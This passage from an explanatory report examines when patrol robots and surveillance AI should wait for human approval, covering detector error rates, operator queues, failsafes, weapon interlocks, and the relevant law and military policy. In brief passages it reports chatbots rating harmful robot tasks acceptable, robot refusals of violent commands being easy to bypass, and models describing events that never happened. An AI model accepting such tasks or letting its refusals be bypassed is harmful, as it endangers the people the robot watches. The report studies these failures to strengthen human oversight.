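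Without information about behaviour, the only sound answer is that nobody can tell, but the prompt did not offer that option. A robot's designer could leave such descriptions out of the instructions, but this would help less with a vision-language model, because the picture shows much of the same information. Deaf people would be at a particular disadvantage with a robot running Mistral, because they might also fail to answer its spoken challenge.

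Azeem and colleagues then asked four chatbots available in December 2023 to rate 31 harmful tasks for a robot. HuggingChat rated ten of them acceptable, ChatGPT eight, Gemini three and Microsoft's Copilot one. All four accepted taking away people's mobility aids. ChatGPT and HuggingChat rejected a task described as "sexual predation" but accepted photographing a shower room every 15 minutes. Three of the four also rated it feasible to sort people entering a building into criminals and non-criminals by appearance, a task someone might well give a patrol robot.

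The chatbots filled in a table once per version of the prompt and did not operate a robot. Azeem and colleagues nevertheless count a model as unsafe after a single failure, comparing it to an aircraft part that fails an early test. This standard is reasonable for a machine with a Taser, though harsh for a chatbot. Newer systems seem better at refusing the obvious cases. Barez (2026) reports in *AI robots can go rogue* that AI-controlled robots rejected directly violent commands, but that these refusals were easy to bypass.

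Refusing a bad order is also different from choosing a good response. *EgoNormia* (2025) contains 1,853 multiple-choice questions about the right way to act in first-person videos of people interacting. The best model of early 2025 scored 54%, compared with 92% for people. There seems to be no published test in which models view patrol footage and choose whether to watch, challenge someone or call the police.

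### Weapon detectors outside the laboratory

Accuracy figures for weapon detectors are much higher. *A Multi-Task Deep Learning Framework for Real-Time Intelligent Video Surveillance* (2026) reports a detector with 94.3% precision (the share of its detections that are right) and 90.2% recall (the share of weapons it finds). The developers tested it on 2,191 images they had not used in training. Only 444 of these contained no weapon, so the precision would probably be far lower at a site where hardly anyone carries one. Precision also does not measure how often harmless scenes trigger an alarm.

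The images used to develop a detector may differ from those captured at the site. *Gun Detection Using Combined Human Pose and Weapon Appearance* (Rastogi, 2025) notes that detectors often have high rates of both false alarms and misses in public places. Its candidate training images for a better detector included a database of guns in films and pictures made by generative AI. A film camera usually gets a better view of a gun than a surveillance camera under a car-park roof.

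Mustafa and Husain (2026), in *From Weapons to Events*, measured how bad views affect performance on a related task, matching photographs of seized knives to a catalogue. Their system's score fell from 86.5% on moderately difficult photographs to 65.3% on hard ones, which had odd angles, poor light or partly hidden blades. Many of the hard ones came from real investigations. British police already use the system, but nobody has measured its accuracy in the field.

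An operator would most like to know a detector's false-alarm rate on cameras its developers had never seen, measured by someone who doesn't sell it, but no one appears to have published that figure. Baltimore County's count of alerts at its schools is probably the nearest substitute, though it doesn't include the number of harmless people who walked past without triggering an alert.

### The wording of the question

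An operator can change a vision-language model's error rates by changing its instructions. *Are Multimodal LLMs Ready for Surveillance?* (Yao, Danesh Pazho and colleagues, 2026) tested whether Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, one of Google's lighter models, could identify anomalous events in short surveillance clips. With a general instruction and three-second clips, the model found 4% of the anomalous clips and raised no false alarms. When the instruction also listed the events that counted as anomalous, such as fighting, the model found 53%, but 19% of its alarms were false. Such a list works only for dangers that its author has thought of.

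*Chain-of-Anomaly Thoughts with Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) calls the tendency to overlook crime a "normality bias". The Ring study suggests that this bias depends on what a model is asked, since the same models rarely reported a crime but readily recommended calling the police. An operator therefore can't assume that a model that is cautious on one question will be cautious on another.

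A question can also combine behaviors that call for different responses. In *Benchmarking Compact VLMs for Clip-Level Surveillance Anomaly Detection Under Weak Supervision* (2026), models must answer "1" for "any deviant, abnormal or criminal behavior" and "0" otherwise. The boy in Florida with a clarinet at his shoulder was arguably behaving abnormally, so "1" would have been a correct answer, but it would have been a poor reason to send the police.

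### A score is not a probability

A yes-or-no answer also doesn't show how close the decision was. *A VLM Answer Is Not an Anomaly Score* (Song and Lee, 2026) explains that a model assigns a probability to each possible answer, then prints the most likely one. If it gives "yes" a probability of 56% for one clip and 94% for another, it prints "yes" for both, so the operator can't raise the threshold to keep only the second.

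Song and Lee tested four open models on UCF-Crime, a standard collection of surveillance videos. They allowed false alarms on 1% of normal footage, or about 14 minutes a day for a camera that runs continuously. At that rate, they detected 1.0% of the anomalous footage using the models' printed answers and 16.5% using the probabilities behind those answers. Asking the models for a rating from 0.0 to 9.0 recovered only part of the difference, because the models used about 13 of the 91 possible values. A patrol system that uses only the printed answer, as the robot in Turin does, discards the information in the probabilities.

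The probabilities may also be uncalibrated. In a calibrated system, 80% of the clips that score 80% show a real threat. Song and Lee tested ranking, or whether anomalous footage scores higher than normal footage. Halving every score in a calibrated system would preserve the ranking, but each score would then be half the actual chance of a threat. The response ladder needs calibrated scores, because a rule such as "summon police above 9.1%" makes sense only if a score of 9.1% corresponds to a 9.1% chance of a threat.

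None of these studies checked calibration on patrol footage, and most sites have too few real threats for their operators to check it. Scores calibrated on a test collection full of crimes would also need correcting, because crimes are rarer in patrol footage.

### What newer models change

Larger models lose less by printing a single answer. On UCF-Crime, Song and Lee found that a model with 2 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) lost 29 points on a 100-point measure of ranking, while one with 38 billion lost 11, though the two models belong to different families. Most of the tests on surveillance footage used small models, which are cheap enough to run on many cameras. The largest models of 2026 may do considerably better, but they would need to be tested separately.

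Better cameras may improve anomaly detection as much as better models. *No Need For Real Anomaly* (2026) describes a method that needs no training on anomalous footage and beats other such methods on several video datasets. It still trails specially trained systems on UCF-Crime, and its developers attribute this gap to the low resolution of the videos.

Newer models still describe events that did not happen. Mustafa and Husain ran three models released in 2026, and a combined system of their own, on 27 public recordings from British police body cameras. An automated judge, which agreed with human reviewers on 96 of 100 sample events, checked each reported event against the recording. It found no support for 14% of the events reported by Gemini 3.1 Pro and 30% of those reported by Nemotron 3 Nano Omni, a smaller open model. The combined system did about as well as Gemini. The four systems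 attributed 28% to 48% of the spoken lines to the wrong kind of speaker, such as an officer instead of a member of the public.

The recordings came mostly from news outlets, so they over-represent dramatic incidents, whereas a patrol robot would mostly film empty corridors. The errors would matter most once the robot had called for help. An officer who reads "the man refused to leave and threatened the guard" can't tell from the sentence whether the guard actually made the threat. Mustafa and Husain recommend that a person check every such statement against the footage before it enters a record, but concede that this may only shift the work of watching. If the robot had already called the police, someone would have to do that check while officers were on their way.

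## Design choices that decide when a person must approve

A person can correct a classifier's mistake only if the system shows her the evidence, waits for her answer and acts on it. The manufacturer makes most of these design choices before delivery, and the owner can often change them afterwards. Hardly anyone has tested them on real patrols, so much of the advice is engineering judgement, although accidents and experiments support parts of it.

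### Which rungs need approval

Whether a person must approve a response depends mainly on how much harm it does if the alarm is false, and on whether anyone can undo it. A robot can record a scene or alert a guard without approval, because the guard can check and decide to do nothing. It should wait for approval before calling the police, giving an electric shock or firing a gun. A spoken challenge may frighten a visitor but rarely does lasting harm, so supervision with veto is probably enough.

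*Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI* (2026), a proposal for armed forces, would not let a model's output directly trigger "kinetic, coercive, or strategically consequential action". The word "coercive" is useful for patrols too, because it plausibly covers calling the police or blocking a doorway with a robot, which a rule about weapons alone would allow.

The US Department of Defense's *Unmanned System Safety Engineering Precepts Guide for DoD Acquisition* (2021) says that software may recommend a person as a target, but a human operator makes the final decision unless senior officials have reviewed the system. This applies to both lethal and nonlethal weapons. Projects may depart from this advice if they record their reasons.

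Designers also have to define what one approval covers. An officer who approves use of the airsoft drone's Taser may intend a single shock, while the software treats the approval as covering repeated shocks until the woman lies still. A narrower approval covers one discharge at one person, and the officer must approve any further discharge separately.

An approval rule fails if the response has a second, unofficial route, like the principal's report at Kenwood.

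### When nobody answers

Suppose a car-park robot requests approval to call the police about a man trying car doors, and no one replies within a minute. The robot can hold (stay and keep filming), withdraw, or proceed with the call. The call may bring armed officers, even though the man may only have forgotten where he parked.

A supervisor's silence doesn't change the chance that the man is a real threat. If that chance was 5% when the robot asked, it is still 5% a minute later. That is below the 9.1% that would justify calling the police, so the robot should hold off. At 50%, as in the earlier gunfire example, it should call. The default for police calls can therefore reasonably depend on the strength of the evidence.

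The same arithmetic is more dangerous when applied to weapons. It would let a gun fire on a 95% score because its operator had left the room. Nobody has shown that such scores are calibrated on patrol footage, and a shot cannot be undone. Refusal is the safer default for any use of force, though it will sometimes leave a victim without help.

A better design passes the unanswered request to a second person before any default applies. *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI* proposes automatically sending ambiguous and high-consequence cases to a higher level of review. This works only if a reviewer is on duty, and a small security company may not be able to afford one overnight.

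Late answers also cause trouble, because an officer may approve a shock 40 seconds after the request, when the man has already put the object down. The Department of Defense guide recommends that approval of a target expire after a period that suits the mission. For a person holding an ambiguous object, that is probably a few seconds.

### One operator and many alarms

How often the default applies depends on the operator's workload. In this invented example, each robot raises 3 alarms an hour, and one operator reviews them in order of arrival, taking 45 seconds on average. The simplest model of such a line is the M/M/1 queue, in which alarms arrive independently at random and review times follow an exponential distribution.

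Let λ be the number of alarms an hour and μ the number of reviews the operator can finish in an hour, here 80. The average wait before a review begins is

λ / (μ(μ − λ))

Twenty robots raise 60 alarms an hour, so the wait is 60 / (80 × 20) hours, or 2.25 minutes. The chance that the operator finishes an alarm's review within a time t of its arrival is 1 − e^(−(μ − λ)t). With a limit of 30 seconds, the results are:

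| Robots | Share of time the operator is busy | Average wait | Alarms decided within 30 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 38% | 27 seconds | 34% |
| 20 | 75% | 2.25 minutes | 15% |
| 25 | 94% | 11.25 minutes | 4% |

Adding five robots increases the reviewer's workload by a quarter but makes the wait five times as long. With 27 robots, alarms arrive faster than the reviewer can check them, so the queue grows indefinitely.

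Now suppose the system applies its default after 30 seconds. With 20 robots, about 51 of the 60 alarms each hour expire before the operator decides. If the default is to proceed, the robots act on those alarms without her approval, and if the alarms are right as rarely as those at the invented gate, about 50 of the actions each hour are against harmless people. If the default is to refuse, the system discards the same alarms, and a real attack has an 85% chance of being among them.

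The 30-second limit is too short, because with these review times even an operator with nothing else to do would finish only 49% of her reviews within it. A second operator sharing the queue would cut the average wait for 20 robots from 2.25 minutes to about 7 seconds, but the two would still miss the limit on more than half the alarms. One operator would need a limit of about nine minutes to decide 95% of the alarms in time. Halving the number of alarms per robot has the same effect on the queue as removing ten robots, so a more accurate detector also gives the operator more time to think.

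A common planning formula leaves out waiting time. *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (2008) gives the basic version, which estimates "fan-out", the number of robots one person can handle. It divides the time a robot can run unattended by the time it needs from the operator, then adds one. Here that gives about 26 robots, but the average wait would then be 29 minutes.

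Real operators probably do worse than the model. *Modeling Workload Impact in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Supervisory Control*, by Donmez, Nehme and Cummings, reports an experiment in which 74 participants supervised a mixed group of simulated vehicles. Vehicles waited longer for attention when the operator was busier. Alarms also come in bursts, since a thunderstorm or a crowd leaving a stadium can trigger alarms on many robots at once. An operator under pressure might work faster, but probably only by looking less carefully.

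Regulators can set how many machines one person may operate. ASSURE (2021), a drone-research alliance, explained that US aviation rules at the time barred one person from operating several commercial drones at once. By contrast, each Super aEgis II operator handles several guns, according to StrategyPage.

### Responses that buy time

The system's behaviour while it waits can make a slow answer good enough. A person walking at 5 kilometres an hour covers about 63 metres during an average review, and 250 metres in the three minutes that the 20-robot queue and the review take together. A camera that spots someone 300 metres from a door therefore leaves time for a decision, but a robot that meets someone at ten metres would have to back away to allow that time.

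Retreat suits robots better than people. A guard who stays put may fear for her life, and officers sometimes shoot out of that fear, but a robot that waits too long may only be damaged. Shocking a person to protect a robot is hard to justify when it could back away. Retreat doesn't help if the person is threatening somebody else, and a robot that backs too far away loses sight of the threat.

Light helps mainly by making the scene easier to see. A steady lamp may show that what looked like a rifle is an umbrella. McClurg's virtual school shooting suggested that light is unlikely to stop an attacker.

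A second viewpoint helps more, as long as a person looks at it and not just the same classifier. A drone on the other side of the car park may show the umbrella's handle.

A guard can switch off a lamp or recall a drone within seconds. He can also cancel a police call, but this is less certain to work as the officers get closer. Nobody can take back a shock, a bullet, tear gas or smoke. It makes sense to try every reversible response first, unless someone is in immediate danger and any delay adds to the harm.

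### Eight soldiers and a robot dog

Another way to spare the operator is to make some decisions in advance. Van Diggelen, van den Bosch and colleagues (2023) explored this for the Dutch Ministry of Defence in *Designing for Meaningful Human Control in Military Human-Machine Teams*. They define "meaningful human control" as people making every decision that affects human values, such as safety or privacy, with enough time and information. Under this definition, a machine may carry out a decision that people have already made.

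The researchers, from the Dutch institute TNO, imagined a robot dog with the abilities they expected in about eight years. It had cameras, heat sensors, microphones and loudspeakers, but no weapon, because the ministry did not plan to arm such robots. In the scenario, an explosion has damaged a block of flats in a fictional country, and nobody knows whether it was an accident or an attack. One team searches for victims while another secretly looks for possible perpetrators. Each team has three soldiers and five robots.

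Eight soldiers walked through this scenario on a treadmill in virtual reality and returned a week later for a workshop on their values. Several said control mattered to them, but they didn't want to have to approve many of the robot's activities. They felt less in control when the robot was out of sight and they didn't know what it was doing. They also found it hard to confirm that someone in the robot's view was not hostile. They wanted the robots to assist and people to remain responsible.

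In response, van Diggelen and colleagues added requirements that the next version of the robot should need less communication and that its display should show clearly where it is and what it is doing. They also suggest moving more decisions to the planning stage. Before launch, for example, a commander could forbid a drone to fly low over civilians. Planners have time to think but know less about what the drone will encounter, so the researchers would keep a way to change the plan at the last minute.

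The soldiers pointed out that missions seldom go to plan. This is a stronger objection to permissions than to prohibitions. If the commander's ban on low flying is unnecessary, the drone gets a worse picture, but unnecessary permission to use a Taser can lead to someone being injured. Even the ban works only if the drone, or a person watching its video, identifies the people below as civilians.

The study is evidence about what soldiers will tolerate. Eight people tried one early design with an unarmed robot, and nobody measured whether a different arrangement led to better decisions. The participants' complaint about constant approvals does fit how the queue works, since requiring approval for everything leaves less time for important requests.

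### When the link fails

Van Diggelen and colleagues list lost connections among the reasons armies want autonomy, since radio may not reach into a tunnel and an enemy can jam it. The designer has to choose separately what the robot's body and its weapon do when the connection is lost.

The Department of Defense guide recommends that an unmanned system enter a safe state if it unexpectedly loses contact for a set time, and that the controller's screen show the loss at once. The set time should be long enough that brief dropouts don't stop the patrol, but short enough that the robot doesn't continue on old instructions. Under Department of Defense weapons policy, a weapon that has lost contact should not choose new targets.

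What counts as safe depends on where the robot is. The guide mentions an aircraft that would fly out of range because nobody had programmed a return point, and an unmanned boat whose steering cable snapped, after which it spun in circles until it ran out of fuel. A car-park robot that stops moving is usually harmless, but not on the fire brigade's access road.

Old messages are a subtler danger. In another of the guide's examples, a drone receives an order to fire just before it loses contact. If the drone resumed where it left off, it might fire minutes later, after the scene had changed. The guide recommends that the drone instead return to its planned or expected state, and suggests limiting how long an undelivered message stays valid.

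Intruders can exploit any of these defaults by jamming the link. They can disable a gun that disarms when it loses contact with its operator. If the gun is set to act alone instead, jamming cuts off the operator and leaves refugees or farmers in front of an unsupervised weapon. Disarming is the better default where guards can reach the place, because a lost link is a reason to send them.

*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes that officers turn the rules of engagement into clauses that a dedicated chip in the drone checks before each manoeuvre. The drone would send back a record of the verdicts when it reconnects. For some kinds of attack, each designated officer's separate legal interlock would have to allow the force, so any one officer could block an attack by forbidding it in advance. But software would reach these verdicts by applying clauses written earlier, so the officers would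 be giving permission in advance, and none of them need have looked at the target. The chip could enforce a rule against shooting civilians only if it had information about who is a civilian.

### A barrier outside the classifier

If the program that labels a man "armed" can also close the firing circuit, one error is enough to get him shot. An interlock puts a separate barrier between the program and the circuit. The Department of Defense guide recommends that a weapon fire only after receiving at least two independent, validated messages in the right order, each from a separate action by the controller. It also recommends keeping the weapon's power cut off until as late as possible. It gives the example of a defensive weapon that detects a false radar image.

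*System and method for authorizing and executing safe semi-autonomous engagement* (2024), a US patent, describes a full approval sequence for a gun or missile launcher on a remote vehicle. The weapon fires only if its fire-control computer has three signals: one that enables the robot, one that arms the weapon and one that pulls the trigger. The sequence runs as follows:

1. The operator sends the detection and firing rules for the area, then the enabling signal.
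2. The robot scans for threats with a neural network and reports those above a set confidence level. It locks on to one and asks for approval.
3. The operator receives still pictures, the type of threat, and a map showing the target, the weapon and her own side's forces.
4. If she approves, her console sends the arming signal through a hardware barrier and specifies which weapon to arm.
5. The robot checks that it kept its lock with high confidence, that approval came in time and that its systems stayed stable.
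6. It notifies the operator, then sends the trigger signal.

An emergency stop can cut the control signals, and a serious fault in a channel puts the system in a safe state. If the time limit runs out without an answer, the default is refusal. The lock on the target must also stay unbroken, because otherwise the operator might approve shooting one man when the gun has moved on to another.

The sequence gives much less protection against a wrong label. If a robot mistakes a farmer for a gunman, it can keep a perfect lock on the farmer, and every check in the fifth step will pass. The patent says the remaining barriers ensure that unintended firing "will not happen" whatever errors occur. That is too strong, because the patent reports no tests of the design. The operator's console also handles all three functions, so a cyberattack on it might defeat several barriers at once.

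The fourth step has a further weakness. Arming the weapon counts as approval to fire, and the robot then pulls the trigger. An operator who arms it "to be ready" would therefore cause a shot, much as in Hawley's account of the second Patriot accident. The guide calls for separate controller actions to arm and to fire, which would let her prepare without shooting.

Stopping should be easier than starting. The guide's example of an abort switch requires two actions in a fixed order, to prevent accidental use. That is reasonable for a drone that might fall on someone, but a gun that fires 14 rounds a second needs a switch that stops it with one action.

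### Footage or a label

The operator in the patent sees still pictures, possibly because the reliable radio channel used for approvals carries little data. Stills can show an object clearly, but they are poor at showing what someone is doing with it. For example, a single frame of a man lifting a long object to his shoulder may not show that he is about to open an umbrella.

An approver should at least see video from the seconds before the alarm and a wider view of the scene. The clarinet case in Oviedo suggests that a reviewer's local knowledge may help more than a sharper picture. Raw footage also has blind spots. Soldiers in the Dutch study noted that a robot dog's viewpoint is about 70 centimetres high, so it may miss what a standing person sees at 180.

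To reduce automation bias, the approver should record her own judgement before the screen shows the system's classification, such as "rifle, 94%". The aircraft experiments suggest this will help only partly. It also adds a few seconds to each review, which matters when the operator is already busy for 94% of the hour. If the link can't carry video, requests to use a Taser or a gun should be denied by default.

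### Cancelling an alert

A cancellation has to reach everyone who received the alert, including anyone it was passed on to. Suppose each recipient independently has a 95% chance of noticing the cancellation, a figure invented for illustration. The chance that all of them notice is then 86% with three recipients and 46% with fifteen, the number who received the Kenwood alert.

Sending alerts to fewer people is therefore the simplest improvement. A stricter design shows the alert only to the reviewers until they confirm it, but everyone else then learns of a real threat later. If others must see the alert early, a cancellation should replace the original message and picture, so that nobody can open the alert and miss the cancellation.

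The system should also show who has not received a cancellation. The Department of Defense guide says that an operator who cancels a command should receive an acknowledgement and needs a way to stop a single machine that ignores an order to its whole group. The equivalent for people is a button marked "seen" and a phone call to anyone who has not pressed it. Software can't withdraw a call that a principal or guard has made on his own phone, so someone must ring the police dispatcher, quote the alert's number and get confirmation that the officers know about the cancellation.

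### Who can change the settings

All the choices above fail if a shift manager can switch the system from "ask first" to "act unless stopped" on a busy night. The setting that matters may also be hard to recognise as a setting. In the Turin patrol robot, a few words in the model's written instructions determine which people should trigger an alarm.

One safeguard is to let the person on duty make the system more cautious alone but require two people, one of them from outside the shift, to make it less cautious. Looser settings could also expire. The maker should have to meet the same conditions, since a software update can change the classifier's errors without changing any settings. Similarly, the Department of Defense guide requires that new behaviour a system learns in use pass validation before the system acts on it, if it affects safety, and that the operator be able to switch learning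 off.

Pressure to loosen approval rules will probably come from systems performing well. Nearly everyone interviewed for *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026) described prior approval as today's default, and many expected to move to supervision. One participant from the energy industry hoped to "incrementally release the human" as confidence grew. Another, who worked on defence surveillance, said national law ruled this out for lethal decisions.

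Confidence in a patrol robot is a weak reason to drop human approval unless someone has counted the robot's errors. If a company checks 300 of its robot's recommendations and finds no mistakes, the true error rate could still be as high as 1% (at 95% confidence). The sample may also lack cases such as a replica rifle or a person who fails to hear an order. A company that plans to drop approval should write down the highest error rate it will accept before the trial starts, and keep approval for any response the trial did not test.

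### What the log records

Besides video and a record of approval, an investigator needs to know what shaped the system's output and how the approver responded. *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI* says staff should be able to trace which model, version, data and rules shaped an output. A patrol system's log should also record what the approver's screen showed, when she opened the alert, what she answered and who received any cancellation. It must distinguish a "yes" from a time-out, because otherwise the 51 automatic actions an hour in the invented example would look like human decisions.

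Logs can also expose bad reviewing before anyone is hurt. An officer who approves every request within two seconds is probably not looking at the pictures. An owner can also mix old alarms with known answers into the queue to measure how often each reviewer confirms real threats and how often they confirm false alarms. The careful and credulous reviewers differed in these two rates. Test alarms take up time in the queue, and they must never reach the police or arm a weapon.

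A copy of the robot's log should be kept where neither the operator nor the maker can edit it. A log kept only on the robot is lost if someone steals or burns the robot, and a log that only the maker can read is of little use in a dispute with the maker.

### The choices applied to three systems

In the last column, "evidence" means that an experiment or investigation supports the choice, though none tested it on the system in question. The other choices are based on engineering judgement.

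| Choice | Unarmed car-park robot | Drone with a less-lethal device | Border gun | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval needed for | Calling the police | Calling the police; each discharge | Every shot, including warning shots | Judgement, using the cost rule |
| Nobody answers | Hold and ask a second person; call only on strong evidence | Back off, keep filming, ask a second person | Hold fire, ask a second operator | Judgement |
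| Link lost | Stop clear of traffic, store video, alert a guard | Disarm, fly to a preset landing place | Disarm, send soldiers | Judgement, in line with the US defence guide |
| Interlock | Software lock on police calls | Separate controls to arm and fire | The same, plus a physical break in the firing circuit | Judgement, informed by the Patriot accidents |
| Approver sees | Video from before the alarm; label afterwards | The same, plus a second viewpoint | Live video, a second type of sensor, positions of own people | Evidence, indirect: experiments on automation bias |
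| Cancellation | Replaces the alert; dispatcher confirms | The same, and disarms the device | Disarms the gun, which reports back | Evidence for alerts: the Kenwood investigation; judgement for weapons |
| Operator's load | Enough staff to keep waits short at busy times | One operator per drone during a confrontation | One operator per gun that is tracking a person | Evidence that busy operators respond later; judgement on the ratios |
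| Looser settings | Site manager and one other person | Two people, then a new test | Two people outside the gun crew, then a new test | Judgement |
| Log | Video, label, decision or time-out, recipients | The same, plus each discharge | The same, plus every change to the interlock | Judgement |

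## Law, military policy and the dispute over human approval

Manufacturers and owners can mostly decide when a machine must wait for human approval. Some laws limit this choice, but courts and legislatures wrote most of the relevant rules for human officers and guards, who may die if they hesitate.

### Imminent threats and reasonable officers

The UN's *Basic Principles on the Use of Force and Firearms by Law Enforcement Officials* (1990) are the closest thing policing has to a world standard, although they are not a treaty. They allow officers to fire at a person in defence of themselves or others against an imminent threat of death or serious injury, and in a few related cases, such as arresting someone who poses that kind of danger. Officers may fire only when milder means are insufficient, and may shoot to kill only when this is strictly unavoidable to protect life. They should normally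 give a warning first and allow time for the person to heed it.

Self-defence can't justify firing a patrol robot's weapon, because the robot has no life to defend. A man who hits a robot with an iron bar is damaging property, and the principles don't allow anyone to shoot him for that. If he turns on a passer-by, an officer might be justified in firing the robot's weapon in defence of others. But whether a threat is imminent depends on what he is about to do, and a classifier detects only what he seems to be holding. Nobody was in danger from the woman in the airsoft building, but her behaviour would have met almost any software test for an attack.

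American police are subject to a different test. In *Graham v. Connor* (1989), the US Supreme Court held that courts must judge police force from the perspective of a reasonable officer on the scene, without hindsight. Courts consider how serious the suspected crime was, whether the person posed an immediate threat, and whether he was resisting or fleeing. The case began with an ambiguous signal. Dethorne Graham, a diabetic who felt an insulin reaction coming on, hurried into a shop for orange juice, saw a long queue and hurried out again. An officer found this suspicious and stopped the car Graham was in, although nothing had happened in the shop. Other officers handcuffed Graham and ignored his explanation, and he suffered a broken foot during the encounter.

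The Court wanted to make allowance for people who must make split-second decisions in tense and dangerous conditions. A robot feels no tension, and losing it costs only money, so there is much less reason to make that allowance for it. The test also judges force from a particular person's perspective. Under prior approval, that person is presumably the officer who pressed the button, and a court can ask what her screen showed. Under advance permission, the closest equivalent is the person who set the conditions hours earlier and never saw the scene. No American court appears to have decided a case of this kind.

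A later ruling, *Barnes v. Felix* (2025), may make the robot's design relevant in such a case. The Supreme Court told judges to consider the whole encounter, not only the moment when the officer felt threatened. If a drone could have backed away and kept filming, the person it shocked could argue that the shock was unnecessary, even if the last second of video looks alarming. The Court did not decide how much it matters if an officer created the danger himself, as he might by sending a robot to block the only exit.

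### A shotgun in a farmhouse

Private owners and guards come under the ordinary law of self-defence and property. The best-known American case about an unattended weapon is *Katko v. Briney* (1971). Edward and Bertha Briney owned an empty farmhouse in Iowa that intruders had repeatedly broken into. In 1967 they fixed a shotgun to a bed and ran a wire from the trigger to the bedroom door. Marvin Katko, who had come to take old bottles and jars, opened the door, and the blast badly injured his leg. A jury awarded him $30,000, and the Iowa Supreme Court upheld the award. An owner may not use force likely to kill or seriously injure someone merely to protect property, and may not use a device to do what he would have no right to do in person.

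Katko was a thief, so a perfect intruder detector would have detected him just as the wire did. In the terms used for the airsoft building, the device correctly identified a trespasser but responded too strongly, so a better sensor would not have protected the Brineys from liability.

The rule leaves open whether a gun trap is lawful when the owner would have had the right to shoot in person, for example if an armed killer opened the door while the family slept. The California Supreme Court rejected this justification in *People v. Ceballos* (1974), a criminal case about a man who had rigged a pistol in his garage that shot a teenager in the face. The court reasoned that a person at the door may realise that deadly force is unnecessary, while a mechanical device has no such discretion and will also shoot a child or a firefighter.

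The software in a modern sentry gun can discriminate to some extent, since a gun that fires only when its camera detects a raised rifle would spare most firefighters. But somebody wrote the firing rule in advance, and it covers only what the sensors can measure. A gun that fires only on an operator's command is not unattended in the sense that worried the court. These cases therefore count mainly against advance permission, and it is unclear how a court would treat supervision with veto. It might ask whether the supervisor had a realistic chance to notice the firefighter.

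The law gives more latitude for less-lethal force. An owner may generally use moderate force to remove a trespasser, usually after asking him to leave. The robot's spoken challenge may therefore be a legal condition for moving up the response ladder, and a spoken challenge to a deaf man arguably does not meet that condition.

### Dallas and San Francisco

In July 2016 a gunman, Micah Johnson, killed five police officers in Dallas and took cover in a college building. Police negotiated with him for hours. According to the police chief, Johnson said he wanted to kill more officers. Police then drove a bomb-disposal robot up to him with about a pound of explosive on its arm and detonated the explosive. A grand jury later declined to charge the officers.

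The dispute is about whether Johnson posed an imminent threat. Nobody seriously doubted that he was a killer, so the case does not test how a robot handles an ambiguous signal. Police argued that the danger to others was real and continuing because he would have shot anyone who approached. Critics replied that he was cornered, and that a robot let the police wait without exposing an officer. Both arguments have some force, but only the critics' argument depends on the robot.

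San Francisco debated the lethal use of police robots in advance, under a 2021 California law that requires police to get local elected officials' approval for military-style equipment, including robots. On 29 November 2022 the city's Board of Supervisors voted 8 to 3 to let police use robots for deadly force when a risk to life was imminent and outweighed every other option. Only a few senior officers could have authorised it. A week later, after protests, the board reversed itself, barred lethal use for the time being and sent the question back to a committee.

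Under the San Francisco policy, a person would have made every decision to kill. Opponents considered prior approval necessary but not enough, because they worried that a robot would make killing easier to order, or that police would come to use it in less extreme cases.

State laws mostly regulate what a drone may carry. North Dakota's 2015 law bars police from arming drones with lethal weapons but does not bar Tasers or tear gas. A 2023 Illinois law bars both lethal and less-lethal weapons on the police drones it covers. Federal law forbids flying a drone with a dangerous weapon attached without FAA permission. These laws were written for aircraft, so they don't cover a ground robot armed with a Taser, and none of them specifies who must approve a robot's call to the police. Human Rights Watch (2023) pointed out that the United States had no government-wide policy on autonomous weapons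 in policing or border control.

### Oversight under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, comes closer to a general duty of human oversight. The duty applies to systems the Act classes as high-risk. Makers must design these systems so that a person can understand their limits, disregard their output and stop them. Makers must also take account of automation bias, which the Act names. Organisations that use these systems must assign oversight to people with the training and authority to do it.

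The duty is to make intervention possible, so supervision with veto can satisfy it. The Act is stricter about systems that identify people at a distance by their faces or other bodily features. At least two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, although EU or national law can exempt police and border authorities. This rule is hard to apply to patrol work. The factory guard of Canh and colleagues, for example, raises an alarm when a face does *not* match a list of staff, and a failure to match probably does not count as an identification.

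The Act's list of high-risk uses has other gaps. It covers software that dispatches emergency services or ranks their calls, but it may well not cover a gun-detecting camera installed by a private school, because the camera looks for objects and does not identify anyone. The camera's alerts can still bring armed police. The Act does not apply to systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes.

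None of these oversight duties was in force at the end of 2026. An amendment postponed the duties for the listed uses from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI built into products that other EU safety laws cover, it postponed them from August 2027 to 2 August 2028.

### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09, requires weapon designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. Scharre (2023), who helped draft the first version in 2012, notes in *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy* that this phrase has not changed since then. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* points out that the directive neither bans autonomous weapons nor requires a "human in the loop", though "appropriate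 levels of human judgment" is easy to misread as requiring a person to approve each shot.

According to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, "appropriate" has no agreed definition, and in 2016 the United States said it was deliberately vague because the right level of human judgment depends on the setting. That is a fair reason not to apply the same rule to a missile interceptor and a guard post. But the designer of a guard post can't tell from the word whether ten seconds and a still picture are enough for a person to decide whether to authorise force.

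The directive defines a semi-autonomous weapon as one that engages only individual targets or specific groups that an operator has selected. An autonomous weapon, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention. An operator-supervised weapon is an autonomous weapon that a person can stop before it does unacceptable damage. The semi-autonomous category is close to prior approval, and the operator-supervised category is close to supervision with veto.

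The first match is loose, because one selection can cover a whole group, such as a particular formation of enemy tanks, though not "tanks" in general. Just Security gives the hypothetical example of a swarm of drones sent against a formation that someone spotted 20 minutes earlier and that has since scattered, which raises the question of whether the drones may hunt for the individual tanks. A patrol drone could face the same problem if an operator selects three men who have climbed a fence and they then run into a crowd of workers leaving a shift.

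The main human approval for an autonomous weapon covers the type of weapon. Three senior officials must approve it before formal development and again before fielding. Among other things, they check that it can complete an attack within the time and area its commander intended, and that it otherwise stops or asks the operator for more input. A substantial change to the algorithms, targets or operating environment requires a new review. This requirement is useful for systems that respond to ambiguous signals, because moving a detector from a storeroom to a busy gate can make nearly all its alarms false with no change to the hardware.

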